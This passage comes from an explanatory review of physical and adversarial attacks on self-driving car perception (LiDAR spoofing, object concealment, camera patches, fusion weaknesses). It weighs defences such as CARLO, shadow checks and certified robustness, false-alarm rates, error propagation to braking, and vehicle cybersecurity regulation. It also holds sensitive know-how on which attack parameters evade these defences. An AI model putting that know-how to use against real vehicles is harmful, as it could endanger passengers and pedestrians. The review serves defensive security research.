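A more basic problem with the test is that each inserted object consists of real measurements of a car or pedestrian, moved to a new scene, so a good detector should find it. The 85.5 per cent may therefore reflect how well the detector recognises cars and pedestrians more than a weakness in fusion. The result does show that the software had no check that rejected most of these copies, such as one for missing shadows or objects that appear suddenly.

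The idea behind the attack is still sound, because when two sensors register the same false object, a fused detector has no conflicting data to flag it. No one has tested whether an attacker can produce that agreement on a moving car, and Khan and Hasan name a physical test as the next step. *SoK*, a review by the same group, also presents a simulation of the combined attack and notes that few studies have examined the fusion step.

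### When fusion helps and when it hurts

These experiments use different detectors, data and definitions of success, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. *Unity is Strength?* (2024) introduced a benchmark that tests such attacks under common conditions. It covers seven fused detectors and five single-sensor detectors, with five types of LiDAR attack and six types of camera attack. Unlike the weather and fault benchmarks, it models its changes to the data on physical attacks on the sensors. The newer ATLAS benchmark manipulates only the LiDAR.

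Fusion helps most clearly when one sensor contradicts what an attacker has fabricated in another and the detector has learned to use the contradiction. Even then, the protection varies. Hallyburton and colleagues found that the simple LiDAR attack rarely fooled most fused detectors, but in ATLAS the camera images gave the fused detector LoGoNet no clear advantage. One likely reason is that the ATLAS test used several times as many false points, and a dense, well-formed group of points can apparently outweigh an image of an empty road.

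Fusing cameras with LiDAR improves a detector's accuracy in normal traffic, but it can also make the detector less secure by giving an attacker another sensor to target. For example, a printed pattern on the road can blind a detector that uses both sensors, while a LiDAR-only detector is immune to it. Dependence on LiDAR is at least as serious a weakness. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* that most fusion methods fail when LiDAR data is disrupted, unless they are trained to handle the disruption.

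On balance, a fused detector is probably still harder to fool through one sensor than a detector that uses only that sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* reports this for networks that combine camera and LiDAR to draw boxes in the image. Cheng and colleagues measured a smaller loss of confidence in fused detectors, which is consistent with this.

It is less clear which kind of fusion is safest. In the tests on image boxes, early fusion resisted attacks better than late fusion. The results of the three-sensor study favour late fusion because no single sensor dominated it, but balanced influence is only an indirect sign of resistance. The two studies also examined different tasks and designs, so neither shows which kind is safest for 3D detection.

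The study of image boxes also tried adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked examples so that it learns to resist them. Early fusion had an advantage with normal training, but the two designs performed about equally well after adversarial training. Training against attacks on only one sensor could make the network easier to fool through the other sensor, and in many cases it reduced overall robustness.

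## Defences against fabricated and concealed objects

Software can check a detection against simple physical facts, for example that a solid car blocks laser beams or that a car cannot appear out of nowhere. Most of these checks run separately from the detector, so engineers can add them without retraining it. They supplement the ambiguity check for stereo cameras and the protections built into some LiDARs, such as timing randomisation. Other defences change the detector, either by training it on attacks or by making its output provably insensitive to small changes in its input.

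### Does the object block the laser?

A real car stops nearly all the laser beams that reach it, so the LiDAR records few points behind it. An attack that injects a couple of hundred false points leaves most beams in that direction unchanged. They pass straight through the supposed car and return from whatever is behind it. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, used this fact in a defence called CARLO, which checks each vehicle that the detector reports:

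1. It selects all points in the frustum that extends from the LiDAR through the vehicle's box and beyond.
2. It calculates the share of those points that lie behind the box: g = points behind the box / all points in the frustum.
3. If g is very low, it accepts the vehicle. If g is very high, it deletes the vehicle.
4. For values in between, it divides the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and traces every beam to find the cells that light passed through. It then calculates f = free cells / all cells, accepts the vehicle if f is low and deletes it if f is high.

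Suppose the detector reports a car 8 metres ahead, and the frustum contains 2,000 points. If the car is real, 60 points might lie on the road in front of it, 1,880 on the car and 60 behind it, because some beams pass through the windows. The fraction of points behind the box, g, is then 60/2,000 = 0.03. If there is no car, only 200 false points, 60 points still lie in front of the box, 200 lie in it and 1,740 lie behind it, so g = 1,740/2,000 = 0.87. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.7 (values chosen for illustration), CARLO would accept the first detection and delete the second.

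A box 4.5 metres long, 1.75 wide and 1.5 high contains 18 × 7 × 6 = 756 cells, each 0.25 metres across. A real car's surface hides most of them from the laser. If beams cross 680 cells, the fraction crossed, f, is about 0.9 and the box is mostly air. Ground points and slightly misplaced boxes can produce a value of f such as 0.4, which leads to the fourth step.

Sun and colleagues placed false vehicles 5 to 8 metres ahead in KITTI scans and counted an attack as successful if a vehicle remained there with confidence above the detector's normal cut-off. CARLO reduced the average success rate to about 5.5 per cent. At least 99.5 per cent of the vehicles it deleted were false, and the real ones it deleted were all at least 40 metres away. The first check takes about 5 milliseconds per vehicle, and the second, the cell check, takes about 100. Few vehicles need the second check, so the average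 is 8.5 milliseconds.

These results apply to attacks with at most 200 points. Sun and colleagues expected that no such check could recognise a false vehicle made of about 1,500 points, and the nine-sensor study later injected more than 6,000 points on the VLP-16. If an attacker moved 1,900 of the 2,000 points in the example into the box, at most 100 would remain behind it. CARLO would then accept the vehicle, because g would be 0.05 or less.

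The same team also built the idea into the detector. Before the normal detector runs, a first network scores each point using the scan as seen from the LiDAR, where false points stand out because their neighbours are much farther away. This lowered the attacks' average success rate to about 2.3 per cent. However, the method requires retraining, and AP on KITTI's moderate level fell from 76.9 to 74.1 per cent for PointPillars and from 78.6 to 76.6 per cent for PointRCNN.

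*Exorcising "Wraith"* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that checks parts of an object instead of the whole. It examines their local shape and whether the density of points fits the object's distance from the sensor.

### The shadow behind an object

Because a solid object blocks the laser, it leaves an empty region behind it, a LiDAR shadow. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, examined 607 objects in KITTI scans by hand and found a shadow behind 98.3 per cent of them. The length of the shadow on the ground is

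l = dh/(H − h)

where d is the distance to the far side of the object, h is its height and H is the height of the LiDAR. A car 1.5 metres high whose far side is 10 metres from a LiDAR mounted at 2 metres casts a shadow 10 × 1.5/0.5 = 30 metres long.

Shadow-Catcher looks for points in the lowest 20 centimetres of an object's shadow. A few stray points are normal near the shadow's edges, so points near the centre line or close to the object count more. If the weighted score is too high, a second program uses how the points cluster to decide whether the object is fake or someone has added points to a real object's shadow.

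In tests with fake cars, pedestrians and cyclists made of up to 200 false points, the shadow check detected 94 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6.9 per cent of real objects. It took 3 to 21 milliseconds per object. Most false alarms came from real objects with a larger object just behind them. Most of the fakes it missed were in places where the LiDAR had received no ground points, which also happens on wet roads.

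Shadow-Catcher is meant for distances up to about 10 metres. In KITTI, a patch of road 2 metres square returns about 860 points at 5 to 10 metres but fewer than 200 at 15 to 20 metres. At the longer range, an attacker who can spoof 200 points can displace enough of the road points to produce a convincing shadow as well as a fake object. Unlike CARLO, Shadow-Catcher also works for pedestrians and cyclists.

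An attacker can also manipulate the shadows used as evidence. If they add points to a real car's shadow, a poorly designed check would reject the car and so conceal it. Hau and colleagues designed the second program to prevent this, and it withstood up to 200 added points. *Invisible but Detected* reports that false shadows can also mislead the detectors themselves.

### Plausible movement

One defence checks whether detected objects move continuously, as real objects must. At ten scans a second, a car closing at 100 kilometres per hour moves 2.8 metres between scans. If the LiDAR measured empty road 8 metres ahead and the next scan shows a parked car there, the detection is suspicious. The check has to allow for hidden areas, because a child can step out from behind a van.

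PhySense, a defence by Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), checks whether what a camera records stays consistent from frame to frame. The team tested it in dataset-based simulations and in real driving, and reports that it also resisted attacks adapted to the defence. It runs some steps in parallel to keep up with the driving software.

Checking objects over time works best against those that appear or jump suddenly. An attacker who moves a false object smoothly can evade the check, as in the frustum attack, where a tracker accepted eight of ten false positions. Waiting for more evidence also delays detection. Four matching scans span 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 4 metres.

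### Agreement between sensors

A solid object in view of several sensors should normally appear in the data from each. A cross-sensor check looks for a LiDAR box with no matching object in the camera image, or a strong radar return where the LiDAR shows free space. The check needs good calibration and nearly simultaneous measurements, and it has to wait for the slowest sensor, often about a tenth of a second. Engineers would have to add it as a separate step to a feature-level detector such as BEVFusion.

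Sensors also disagree without an attack. In the road test of objects that fool all three sensors, the LiDAR missed the unaltered car in 3 per cent of frames while the other two sensors detected it, so an alarm for every disagreement would have gone off at least that often. With the objects in place, all three sensors usually missed the car at the same time, so a check for disagreement would usually have missed the attack.

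The value of this check in complete driving systems is uncertain. *Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems against LiDAR attacks* (Yoshida, Sato et al., 2025) describes fusion as a countermeasure that nobody has thoroughly validated in practical systems, and presents a first framework for testing it in the driving software Autoware Universe.

### Why concealed objects need different checks

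CARLO and Shadow-Catcher check only boxes that the detector has reported, so they never examine a concealed object, which has no box. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) found in *You Can't See Me* that some removal attacks defeated published defences, including one designed to find hidden objects.

Software has to find a concealed object from the traces it leaves in the sensor data. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) reverses the shadow check. Its method looks for empty regions in the point cloud and then locates the obstacle that must have caused each one. This can show that an obstacle is there and how far away it is, but not whether it is a car or a bicycle.

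When an adversarial object conceals a car, the car's own points remain in the LiDAR scan. *An Online Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that uses these points to detect the attack. The program removes the road surface from the scan and groups the remaining points ahead of the self-driving vehicle. If it finds a group where the detector reports nothing, the vehicle slows down and the program places three boxes within the group, deletes the points inside them and runs the detector again. A learning algorithm keeps adjusting the boxes to raise the detector's confidence while keeping them small. If the detector then reports a car, the program deletes the points in the same regions of the next three scans and confirms the attack if the car appears in at least two.

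On KITTI scans, this method found 81 to 97 per cent of the concealed cars 40 to 65 metres away, but took 2.6 to 5.1 seconds. In a simulation at 32 kilometres per hour, the undefended car detected the obstacle 11 metres ahead and hit it, while the defended car confirmed it 25 metres ahead and changed lanes. At motorway speed, a search of several seconds would usually end too late.

*Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which Zhang and colleagues also presented as a poster in 2026, replaces its predecessor's search with a neural network. The network estimates the surface of the hidden car from the suspicious group of points. The program then deletes every point too far from this surface and gives the cleaned scan to the detector. The network produces a coarse surface of 128 points for groups of up to 256 points, and a detailed one of 512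 points for larger groups.

The table compares the methods on KITTI scans with the car 10 to 50 metres away. The first two rows cover four kinds of attack, and the other rows cover two.

| Method | Concealed cars found (%) | Time per scan (seconds) | Distance covered at 50 km/h (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface estimate (2025) | 88–95 | 0.05–0.06 | less than 1 |
| Search with boxes (2024) | 75–88 | 2.1–3.2 | 29–44 |
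| Search for shadows | 83 | 17–18 | about 240–250 |
| Smoothing the scan | 4–12 | 0.3 | 4 |

The surface method also found 87 to 92 per cent of cars concealed by kinds of attack it had not been trained on. On a vehicle with a real LiDAR, it found 87 to 93 per cent of parked saloon cars and 80 per cent of vans. Most of these tests took about 0.05 seconds per scan, although the reported average with another car passing was 0.44 seconds. The road tests used only 30 scans per condition, all chosen because the attack had succeeded.

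This approach cannot help when a laser has removed the car's points, because there is no surface left to estimate. For that case, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose two checks, one for false shadows and one of the points' horizontal direction. In tests on simulated and real attacks, the shadow check detected 91.2 per cent of attacks and correctly passed 82.5 per cent of normal data. The direction check detected every attack and correctly passed 99.98 per cent of normal data.

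Both checks deal with synchronised removal. High-frequency removal leaves scattered noise instead of a clean gap, so the same rates may not apply. The group that tested high-frequency removal against a car at 60 kilometres per hour has also studied how to detect it. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) covers both carrying out and detecting LiDAR spoofing at high speed and long distance. A moving car is a harder test for a detection method than a stationary one, because the attack's effect changes from scan to scan as the car approaches.

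### Training on attacks

Adversarial training changes the detector's weights instead of adding a check. The full method searches for the most damaging attack on each training scene, within set limits, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting error. Researchers often just add a fixed collection of attacked scenes to the training data.

Retraining works much better against some attacks than others. It stopped most of the rooftop attacks by Tu and colleagues with almost no loss of normal accuracy. When Sun and colleagues added false vehicles to the training scans, the success rate of their laser attack fell only from 83.6 to 70.1 per cent on PointPillars and from 88.3 to 79.7 per cent on PointRCNN. Average precision for the real cars that are hardest to detect also dropped by more than 10 per cent, apparently because the detectors had become less likely to recognise sparse groups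 of points as cars, and a partly hidden car also appears as a sparse group of points.

Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried adversarial training against objects near or on a car. With 100 attacked scans for each of two attacks, the retrained detector found only about 10 per cent of the concealed cars. In fused detectors, as described earlier, training against attacks on one sensor can also make the other sensor easier to exploit.

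*Dynamic Defense for Car-borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection* (2025) generates several new detectors while the car is running and combines their results, so an attacker cannot optimise an object against a fixed network. This defence should help less against high-frequency removal, which removes points regardless of which detector is used.

None of these methods guarantees anything about an attack that the researchers did not try.

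### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness means a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a particular output. One common method, randomised smoothing, runs a network many times on copies of the input with random noise added and takes the majority answer. Suppose the question is whether there is a car at a certain place, and a share p of the noisy copies gives the answer "yes". The majority cannot change as long as the total change to the input is smaller than

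R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. With noise of 10 centimetres on every coordinate, R is 12.8 centimetres. The total change is the square root of the sum of all the squared shifts, so the guarantee covers one point that moves 12.8 centimetres, or 100 points that move 1.28 centimetres each. Spoofing moves hundreds of points by metres. The guarantee also doesn't cover added or deleted points.

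Voting can defend against added and deleted LiDAR points, and it extends to two sensors. Suppose a fixed rule sorts the LiDAR points into 100 groups and cuts the camera image into 100 strips. A fused network then makes 100 predictions, each from a different group and strip, and each prediction counts as one vote. If 80 votes are for "car", an attacker has to change at least 30 of them to remove the majority. Each added or deleted point affects only one vote, as does each altered strip. A patch that touches 15 strips, combined with 14 added or deleted points, therefore cannot change the answer, because it can change at most 29 votes.

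Dividing the points among 100 votes severely reduces accuracy. KITTI cars 20 to 25 metres away return an average of 208 points, which leaves about two for each vote, far too few to recognise a car. With ten groups, each vote would have about 20 points, but even a unanimous result would be safe against only four changed votes. Adding more noise in the smoothing method similarly extends the guarantee but blurs the shapes that the network needs.

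A guarantee for 3D detection would also have to cover the position, size and heading of the box, because reporting a car in the wrong lane is unsafe. Computing time is another obstacle, since these methods run the network many times. *ARES* (2025) schedules certifiably robust detection against adversarial patches more efficiently, and processed up to 8.9 times as many frames per second as its baseline. Current certificates cover much smaller changes than the physical attacks on LiDAR described above produce.

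### The false-alarm problem

At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so even a check that raises a false alarm in only 0.1 per cent of frames produces 36,000 × 0.001 = 36 false alarms an hour. The next table applies the same calculation to the published rates. It assumes that each rate applies once per scan and, for Shadow-Catcher, that one real object is always in range.

| Check | Attacks found (%) | False alarms (%) | False alarms an hour |
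|---|---|---|---|
| Direction check (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues) | 100 | 0.02 | 7 |
| CARLO (Sun and colleagues) | about 95 | up to 0.5 | up to 180 |
| Shadow-Catcher, first step (Hau and colleagues) | 94 | 6.9 | about 2,500 |
| False-shadow check (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues) | 91.2 | 17.5 | 6,300 |

CARLO wrongly deleted about one real vehicle per 200 scans. This is a rough conversion from the share of deleted vehicles that were real, which Sun and colleagues report for a test with a false vehicle in every scan.

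Real attacks are so rare that almost every alarm would be false. If a car faced one attack in 10,000 hours of driving, a check that raised 36 false alarms an hour would raise 360,000 for each attack. A higher detection rate would hardly change this ratio.

Requiring several frames to agree helps if the errors are independent. With a 0.1 per cent error rate, the chance that at least two of three frames are wrong is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million, which would mean about one false alarm every nine hours. But a misleading object usually stays in view. In simulated drives at 25 kilometres per hour, the 2025 surface method reported a false car in 2.1 per cent of frames near a bus shelter. The approach began 35 metres away and would last about 50 frames, so on average about one frame per approach would contain a false car. If the errors come in runs, requiring a second frame to agree filters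 out few of them.

A false alarm from a check for concealed objects may cause needless braking, whereas one from CARLO deletes a real vehicle from the detector's output. Lowering the object's confidence score or looking for other evidence is therefore safer than removing the object at once.

Most of these tests are also too small to measure the rates that matter. The 2024 search method produced no false vehicle in 30 frames beside a simulated billboard, which is still compatible with a true rate of almost 10 per cent. Even nine hours of driving without a false alarm would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that false alarms occur less than about once every three hours. Showing that they occur less than once every 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a false alarm, which a company with thousands of cars could record in a day.

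## From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

A detection error endangers people only if it changes how the car moves. After detection, the software tracks objects, predicts their paths and plans a manoeuvre. Each step can correct an error, pass it on or enlarge it. Most attack experiments tested only the detector, so they don't show what the car would have done.

Two reviews of this research help answer that question. Both titles begin with "SoK", short for "systematisation of knowledge". The *SoK* by Zhang, Luo and colleagues draws on 121 papers to trace the effects of sensor attacks on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. The *SoK* by Khan, Islam and Hasan classifies 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles.

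### A graph of how errors spread

Zhang and colleagues draw a system error propagation graph for each attack, with three types of node. Attack nodes represent what the attacker does, such as sending laser pulses into a LiDAR. Error nodes represent wrong information inside the software, such as a false box, a wrong track or a wrong plan. Impact nodes represent physical results, such as hard braking or a collision. Arrows link the nodes, and some apply only under a condition. For example, a false LiDAR detection reaches the final list of objects only if LiDAR outweighs the cameras in the sensor fusion.

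The nodes also have properties that determine whether an error can continue.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | How exactly the attacker controls the error |
| Continuity | Whether the error appears in one frame, in several or in all of them |
| Intensity | How far the error exceeds ordinary faults |
| Moving target | Whether the attacked vehicle is moving |
| Changing error | Whether the error changes over time, like a false object that moves |
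| Distance | How close the error is to the attacked vehicle |

By default, each error inherits the properties of the error that caused it, but several rules can change them. Factors outside the attacker's control, such as weather, limit precision to medium. An attack that works in fewer than 90 per cent of frames gets at most medium continuity, although tracking can raise this to high by filling the gaps between detections. An error needs at least medium continuity to affect tracking and high continuity to affect prediction, and in both cases it must also change over time. An error can cause braking or a collision only if it is close to a moving vehicle.

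Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. The ratings are coarse and the graphs contain no probabilities, so the graphs can show where an attack is likely to fail but not how often. Fifteen security researchers checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every point, but only 53 per cent were satisfied with the treatment of uncertainty.

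### A false vehicle ahead

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the graph with a LiDAR attack that fabricates a vehicle in front of the car. The attack can lead to hard braking in two ways.

The direct way for an attacker to cause a wrong manoeuvre is by faking a vehicle so close that the planner brakes at once. This is difficult because a real object less than 5 metres away returns a dense group of points, which the attacker would have to imitate.

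The second way starts farther from the car and goes through tracking and prediction:

1. The detector reports a false vehicle at medium distance, and the fusion step accepts it.
2. In the following scans the false vehicle changes position. The tracker links these detections and calculates a speed.
3. The prediction software extends this movement into the next few seconds and finds that the false vehicle will soon be in the car's way.
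4. The planner brakes for the predicted conflict.

The false points never have to come close to the car, because prediction turns an error at medium distance into a danger at short distance. How hard the car brakes depends on how fast the gap seems to be closing. If the false vehicle appears to keep a constant speed, the braking needed to avoid it is

a = u²/2d

where u is the closing speed and d is the gap. With a gap of 30 metres, a closing speed of 5 metres per second requires only 0.4 metres per second squared, which passengers would hardly notice. At 20 metres per second it requires 6.7, close to an emergency stop.

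Zhang and colleagues think the second way is feasible with existing techniques. That seems optimistic for newer LiDARs, since the nine-sensor study could arrange false points in a chosen shape only on the old VLP-16. The closest supporting evidence is the simulated frustum attack, which got past a tracker. A false wall stopped a vehicle in a physical test, but the software was only reacting to an obstacle in its path, so the result doesn't confirm the steps through tracking and prediction.

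### Seconds and scans

Concealing a real object requires a longer attack, and the 60-kilometre-per-hour experiment shows how long. The equipment could follow a LiDAR from 110 metres away, and against one sensor the attack remained almost fully effective until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian. At 60 kilometres per hour, or 16.7 metres per second, closing from 110 to 20 metres takes

90/16.7 = 5.4 seconds

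A LiDAR that scans ten times a second completes 54 scans in that time. To stop within the remaining 20 metres, the car has to brake at

v²/2d = 16.67²/(2 × 20) ≈ 6.9 metres per second squared

This deceleration is just below the limit of 7 metres per second squared that Uber had set for automatic braking. If the software had recognised the pedestrian at 60 metres, braking at 2.3 metres per second squared would have been enough. An interruption in the attack can therefore prevent the collision if it happens at long range, but may come too late if the vehicle is already close.

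The calculation also assumes that the car brakes as soon as the pedestrian reappears. A tracker that requires four consecutive detections needs at least another 0.3 seconds, during which the car travels 5 metres. Stopping in the remaining 15 metres would require a deceleration of about 9.3 metres per second squared, which is near the limit of good tyres on a dry road. If the car could brake at only 7 metres per second squared, it would hit the pedestrian at about 30 kilometres per hour. Brakes also need time to reach full force, so the real impact would be faster.

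### How tracking filters errors and prolongs them

Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object should be and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the tracker relies on the measurement. With K = 0.3, a single detection 1 metre out of place moves the estimate by only 30 centimetres, and correct measurements soon pull it back. Six consecutive detections with the same error move it by 88 centimetres, even without counting their effect on the estimated speed. This is why Zhang and colleagues emphasise continuity.

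When a detection is missing, the tracker can keep the object at its predicted position. If it does so for five scans, it bridges a gap of half a second, in which a car at 60 kilometres per hour travels about 8 metres. An attack that hides an object it already tracks for only two or three scans may then have no effect on the planner. But the tracker can also keep a false vehicle for half a second after the attack stops, and the planner can keep braking for it during that time.

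Filtering can help an attacker hide an object that the tracker has not yet confirmed. Suppose the tracker requires four consecutive detections and the detector finds a partly concealed pedestrian in half of the scans. If the scans are independent, the chance of four detections in a row within 54 scans is about 85 per cent. If an attack lowers the detection rate to one scan in ten, the chance drops to about 0.5 per cent. The detector would still find the pedestrian about five times, but the tracker would almost certainly not pass the pedestrian to the planner. Consecutive real scans are similar, so detections come in runs more often than this calculation assumes.

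Tracking can also fail when an object's position is correct. Apollo and Autoware use an object's class to help match new detections to existing tracks. Zhang and colleagues ran BEVFusion with a separate tracker and prediction network on a nuScenes recording, and changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's track and started a new one, which was too short for the prediction network to use. Uber's software lost the history of the woman in Tempe in much the same way, although no attack was involved.

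In a second demonstration, BEVFusion missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead when the LiDAR data was delayed by one second. In a third, an error of less than a metre in the car's estimate of its own position made the prediction software predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. These single examples, produced by editing recorded data, show that such errors can spread but do not establish a success rate.

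### What most often stops an attack

The first obstacle Zhang and colleagues name is sensor fusion, because a camera may still detect an object that an attacker has removed from the LiDAR data. They don't count how many attacks each obstacle would stop. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation in their review were tested with fusion, so nobody has shown that the errors caused by the other 55 would survive it.

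Many attacks are also too imprecise or too intermittent to turn a wrong detection into a wrong manoeuvre. Lighting, weather and imperfect aiming change the effect from one frame to the next, and attackers rarely know the target's exact sensors and software. In an earlier study of attacks on trajectory prediction, sustaining an error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

An error usually has to be close to the car to cause an emergency reaction, but nearby objects fill more pixels and return more laser points, which makes them harder for an attacker to hide or imitate. The rooftop object described earlier was an exception, hiding nearby cars from one version of PIXOR more easily than distant ones.

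Complete driving software contains further obstacles to an attack that tests of separate neural networks leave out. Apollo uses its neural prediction network only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and otherwise relies mainly on the lanes. It also smooths the paths of objects and may make no prediction for one that moves too slowly. One published attack causes small errors in the detected position of a parked car, so that prediction software expects the car to move. According to Zhang and colleagues, this attack would fail against Apollo because Apollo would not make a prediction for a parked car.

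Some detection errors matter only in particular traffic situations. Detecting a car late may be harmless on an otherwise empty road but cause a crash at a junction. To exploit such an error, an attacker has to create the right situation or wait for it.

The graph assumes separate modules for detection, tracking, prediction and planning, and the review excludes networks trained end to end. In a network like Waymo's, an error could reach the planner through learned features without appearing as a false or missing box, so checking the list of objects might not stop it.

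### What the studies leave untested

Khan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different approach. Of their 48 studies, 41 manipulate the input of a sensor and only seven attack systems that fuse several sensors. Two of those seven concern how the vehicle works out its own position, and the other five concern how it perceives other objects. Some attack a single sensor and observe the effect on the fused result, so attacks coordinated across several sensors are even rarer.

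A second gap is that none of the studies examines an attack that slowly makes perception worse. They look for immediate effects, such as a missing car or a misread sign. Khan and colleagues suggest that malicious software could gradually change a LiDAR's calibration. Such a change could be hard to tell from ordinary wear, because calibration also drifts as vehicles are used.

The third gap is the shortage of physical tests. Only 15 of the 48 studies include real-world tests, and even fewer cover different weather conditions. Most rely on datasets such as KITTI or on simulators, which don't reproduce how a laser beam spreads or how bright light saturates a camera.

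Khan and colleagues blame these gaps partly on cost, since a coordinated attack requires equipment for several sensors and access to a vehicle that fuses them. Common simulators were built to develop driving software, so they lack realistic models of sensor attacks. The work also requires specialists in signal processing, machine learning and vehicle engineering, who rarely belong to the same research group. Finally, they blame the belief that fusion is secure in itself.

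*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides the threats into eight kinds of attack on a vehicle's data, models or inputs. Nearly all the experiments in the preceding sections test only one kind, evasion, which means changing what the sensors measure while the vehicle is in use. The others include poisoning the training data, intercepting data between components, and copying a model by sending it many inputs and recording the outputs.

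The eight kinds of attack differ in the access they need. Evasion can require little more than a line of sight to the car, whereas poisoning usually requires access to the company's data or software. Copying a model can be difficult, but the copy is reusable and could give an attacker something close to the white-box access that many adversarial objects depend on. Because a fleet runs the same software, an object developed on the copy might work against every car in it. Gupta and Passerone rate camera attacks as the easiest, because a printed pattern may be enough, and radar attacks as the hardest. These ratings are their own judgement, not experimental results.

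### Is fusion wrongly assumed to be secure?

Khan and colleagues support this claim mainly by noting that 16 of the 48 studies propose fusion as a defence without showing that it would stop the attack they studied. This supports the narrower criticism that researchers recommend fusion without testing it. Someone can recommend fusion as a useful precaution without believing that it solves the problem. The 16 even include *Fusion is Not Enough*, the study of camera patches by Cheng and colleagues.

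In *Navigating Threats*, a survey of attacks on LiDAR, Guesmi and Shafique (2024) give a more cautious version of the assumption behind fusion, that at least one sensor will provide reliable information under most conditions. An object that deceives the camera, LiDAR and radar together makes this assumption false. Attacks can also succeed when the assumption holds, as in the camera-patch experiments, where the detectors failed even though the LiDAR data were correct.

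In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five systems that combine a camera with radar, two for 3D detection and three for estimating depth. They altered either the images or the radar points in nuScenes recordings, never both at once. The eight camera attacks included several kinds of blur and the distortion caused by an extra lens.

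Even moderate camera attacks made both detection and depth estimates much worse, although the radar data remained correct. The three radar attacks had smaller effects, especially on detection. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the systems' strong dependence on detailed camera features and to the way the systems filter and weight radar points. The small effect of the radar attacks is therefore weak evidence that radar is hard to attack, because a detector that hardly uses its radar data loses little accuracy when those data are wrong. Such a detector also can't use correct radar data to compensate when the camera fails.

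Khan and colleagues are right that fusion needs its own security tests. Their simulated attack adds little support for this because it had no control tests, like *Cross-Modal Phantom*. Their review also doesn't show that fusion makes a car easier to attack overall. Their position is compatible with that of Zhang and colleagues, who treat fusion as a serious obstacle to attacks on a single sensor. Fusion probably stops many of these attacks, but too few have been tested against it to know how many.

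### Accident or attack: which rules apply

Industry standards separate these errors by cause. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a failed circuit. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a fault, for example when glare blinds a camera or a detector fails to recognise an unfamiliar kind of trailer. It also covers foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats. Engineers using it sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They redesign the system to handle known hazards and use tests and road data to look for unknown ones.

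ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity from a vehicle's design to the end of its life. Engineers list what an attacker might want to affect, work out possible routes of attack, and rate the harm and feasibility of each. One way to rate feasibility is to consider the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment that an attacker would need. Whether an attack is white-box or black-box therefore affects the estimated risk.

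Deceptive objects and signals don't fit neatly into this division, because the same weakness can cause an accident or serve an attacker.

| Cause of the error | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| Glare hides a vehicle from a camera | Yes | No |
| The bars of a fence confuse a stereo camera | Yes | No |
| Someone projects a pattern that has the same effect | Only the underlying weakness | Yes |
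| An ordinary couch on a roof hides the car below | Yes | No |
| Someone puts an optimised object on the roof | Only the underlying weakness | Yes |
| Pulses from another car's LiDAR create false points | Yes | No |
| Someone sends false pulses on purpose | Only the underlying weakness | Yes |

If the safety and security teams work separately, each may leave the weakness to the other. The safety team could dismiss an optimised object as too unlikely to occur by chance, while the security team could overlook it because nobody has broken into the vehicle's electronics. A shared list of known detector weaknesses would reduce this risk.

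The ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new types of vehicle in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cyber risks and show that it has assessed and treated the risks to each vehicle type. Many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434 to do this. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, such as with a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. That wording is broad enough to include LiDAR spoofing, but the regulation doesn't set a maximum success rate for such attacks or require tests with lasers or adversarial objects.

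The United States doesn't apply this approval system, so Regulation 155 doesn't cover Waymo's and Tesla's American robotaxis. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

Separate UN rules cover automated driving itself. Regulation 157 applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision by the driver. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Since 2023 it has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. It also requires protection against cyberattacks in line with Regulation 155. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft would require manufacturers to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Manufacturers would also have to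 monitor their vehicles in use and report safety problems.
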